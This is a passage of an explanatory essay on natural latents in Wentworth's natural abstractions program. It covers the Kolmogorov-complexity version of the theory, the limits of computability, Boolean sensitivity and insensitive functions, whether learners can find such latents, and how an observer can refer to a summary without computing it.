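Wentworth and Lorell also have a version without probabilities. In their forum post *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, a customer points at an unfamiliar drink and orders "one of those". The bartender checks by pointing to a picture, and the customer gets the expected drink. Both are Solomonoff inductors, ideal predictors that consider every program that could have produced their data and favor short ones. Wentworth and Lorell ask how two such predictors can settle on the same category after pointing at one or two examples.

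The redefinition replaces entropies with program lengths. A string Λ mediates between data strings x₁ and x₂ if Λ plus a separate addition for each string is nearly the shortest way to produce both. A string Λ′ is redundant if, for each data string, Λ′ plus an addition is nearly the shortest way to produce that string alone. The main theorem is that if Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, a short program can compute Λ′ from Λ, up to error terms that depend on how close these descriptions are to the shortest and grow only logarithmically with the lengths involved.

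For example, let x₁ and x₂ each contain the same random 1,000-bit block and 5,000 bits of their own noise. The shortest description of both takes about 11,000 bits, and of either one alone about 6,000. Setting Λ to the shared block satisfies both conditions, since 1,000 + 5,000 + 5,000 = 11,000 and 1,000 + 5,000 = 6,000. An empty Λ does not mediate, because describing x₁ and x₂ separately takes 12,000 bits. Setting Λ to all of x₁ mediates but is not redundant, because x₁ followed by the noise of x₂ is 5,000 bits longer than the shortest description of x₂.

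The inductors handle several kinds of drink by dividing the instances into groups, so that each group has its own natural latent and strings from different groups share no information. If such a division exists, it is unique, because strings that share information must go in the same group. Pointing at a single drink then picks out a whole category. The post assumes that both inductors have the same background knowledge and have observed the same drinks.

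A commenter on *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies*, the forum version of Wentworth and Lorell's paper, says the theorem that compares strings instead of distributions is robust in cases where the probabilistic theorems are not. With strings, there are no probabilities for the agents to disagree on, but both agents must have the same data.

The computing problem is worse than before because everything in the post is uncomputable, as the post acknowledges. The "short program" that translates Λ into Λ′ may run for any length of time, so p(s) and s count as the same latent. The division into drinks has the same weakness. If two strings are the halves of a generator's output, an ideal inductor puts them in one group, but a fast observer sees no connection between them.

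Replacing K with its time-bounded version Kᵗ does not obviously help, because the proof uses the chain rule for K, and the corresponding rule for Kᵗ fails if one-way functions exist. A reviewer of the post asked whether the result carries over to some efficiently computable counterpart of Kolmogorov complexity, and mentioned having developed an unpublished one. *Relaxing the Kolmogorov Structure Function for Realistic Computational Constraints* (Lee, Finn and Ermon, 2022) generalizes a related quantity, Kolmogorov's structure function, to a version that is efficient to compute and can account for a limited observer's constraints. This version describes how well a description of a given size fits one dataset, but doesn't compare the concepts of two observers.

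The same reviewer pointed out that the post has no rigorous example of such a latent and suggested constructing one by running a long program that halts on every input on several random inputs. The program should then be a natural latent of the outputs. The reviewer also saw a resemblance to sophistication, which separates a string into a model and random detail.

However, sophistication and the complexity of a natural latent can differ greatly. A random 1,000-bit block repeated ten times has a sophistication near zero. If the ten copies are ten separate observables, the block is a natural latent with 1,000 bits of complexity. The natural latent depends on how the data is divided into observables, and a single string has no such divisions.

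### Functions that tolerate missing inputs

*maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* describes Wentworth's other route to shared concepts. It argues that observers won't know every input to a prediction that has many, so such a prediction is useful only if the unknown inputs rarely change it. A natural ontology, or set of concepts, would then consist mostly of such insensitive functions.

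The post *$500 Bounty/Prize Problem* contrasts exclusive-or and majority vote as two extremes. If a single input of an exclusive-or is unknown, nothing is known about the result. If 10% of many random bits are unknown, the majority vote of the other 90% still agrees with the full vote about nine times in ten, by the normal approximation.

Computer scientists measure this precisely with a quantity called sensitivity. *Smooth Boolean functions are easy* (Gopalan, Nisan and colleagues, 2015) defines the sensitivity of a yes-or-no function as the largest number of bits, in any one input, that would each change the answer if flipped alone. The paper gives efficient algorithms for functions with low sensitivity. It also describes a conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019, that a shallow decision tree can compute every such function, meaning that a few well-chosen questions about the input settle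 the answer.

A latent with low sensitivity has a fast reader, which is one of the conditions for a bounded natural latent. The reverse isn't true, because exclusive-or is fast to compute and has the highest possible sensitivity. Worst-case sensitivity is also too strict for Wentworth's purpose. When 1,001 people vote and the margin is a single vote, any of the 501 people in the majority could change the result by switching their vote. Averaged over random votes, only about 25 people could.

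*Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) extends sensitivity to text by counting the separate parts of a sentence where an edit to each could change the label. It argues that sensitivity predicts which tasks are easy for machine learning, because the output of a low-sensitivity function can be predicted from many different parts of the input.

A natural latent can still be sensitive to small errors in observation. Readers of Wentworth's post argued over a system of bits in which each random step preserves the exclusive-or of all the bits. If the system has 1,000 bits and runs for a long time, the exclusive-or is a natural latent between its first and last states, because each state determines it and the random steps erase everything else. It is not at all redundant across different parts of a single state. An observer who misreads 1% of the bits can do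 practically no better than guess the exclusive-or, although the same observer can count the ones to within about three.

Insensitivity explains why observers with imperfect senses would share a count and not an exclusive-or, whatever their computing budgets. The post leaves open a general theory that could take any function and measure which quantities are sensitive and which are not.

### Whether a learner would find the latent

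Like usable information, the bounded definition requires fast programs to exist but doesn't require that anyone can find them. Suppose both observables contain the same message, encrypted with one fixed key and a fresh random number for each observable. Fast programs with the key built in can read the message, but no fast learning algorithm will find them if the cipher is secure.

The definition must at least treat readers and tests alike. If readers may contain the key but tests may not, the message is redundant and a constant mediates, but the derivation fails because the comparison test contains the key. If neither may contain it, the message is no longer redundant. Either choice is consistent, but only the second matches what a learner without the key could do.

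One critic of the natural abstractions program, Wentworth's broader project, argued that if the claim is that all minds learn the same concepts, the theory should prove that learners can find them from a reasonable number of examples and in a reasonable time. The critic also wanted a proof that abstraction is essential, meaning that a learner without it would do worse.

Wentworth answered that efficient learning was "entirely the wrong question". He argued that few minds may use a concept even if it is easy to learn. Many systems might also converge on some abstractions when the full range is too hard to learn. He thought the open question was whether a wide variety of systems benefit from abstraction as he defines it. He expected that a way of measuring abstractions in real systems would settle this, and that proofs would follow. The critic replied that it was unclear how to state that question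 rigorously for a given learner, and that a rich class of models that can be learned efficiently would be evidence.

Learnability is necessary for convergence, since minds can't converge on a concept that none of them can learn, but Wentworth is right that it doesn't ensure convergence. The translation result doesn't depend on learnability because it starts from observers who already have a reader, a mediator and a sampler. The prediction that different minds will end up with the same concepts does depend on it, and the theory of natural latents does not yet bound the number of examples or steps that a learner needs.

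### Referring to a summary without computing it

In another exchange, Wentworth argued that an observer can use a concept without working out its content. His example is the genetic sequence that trees of a species have in common. Nobody can hold it in mind, but people can recognize that such a summary exists, name it, and reason about what it would predict or how to estimate it. He also points out that when people first saw under a microscope that wood consists of cells, they took this as a new fact about a concept they already had, rather than concluding that the things they had called trees were something else.

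The second row of the table is an example. Bob has only p(s) and can't compute s, but he can refer to it as "the input that gives this output" and can check any candidate with one run of p. He and Alice can therefore agree on which value they mean, even though only she has it.

Bob still can't use s to predict anything. If Alice encrypts her next message with s as the key, being able to describe the key doesn't help him read the message. To refer to something, an observer also needs some reason to think it exists. Biologists had evidence that trees share their genes long before anyone read a genome. A fast observer who sees the two halves of a generator's output has no evidence that they share a seed, and would talk about the seed only after someone mentioned it.
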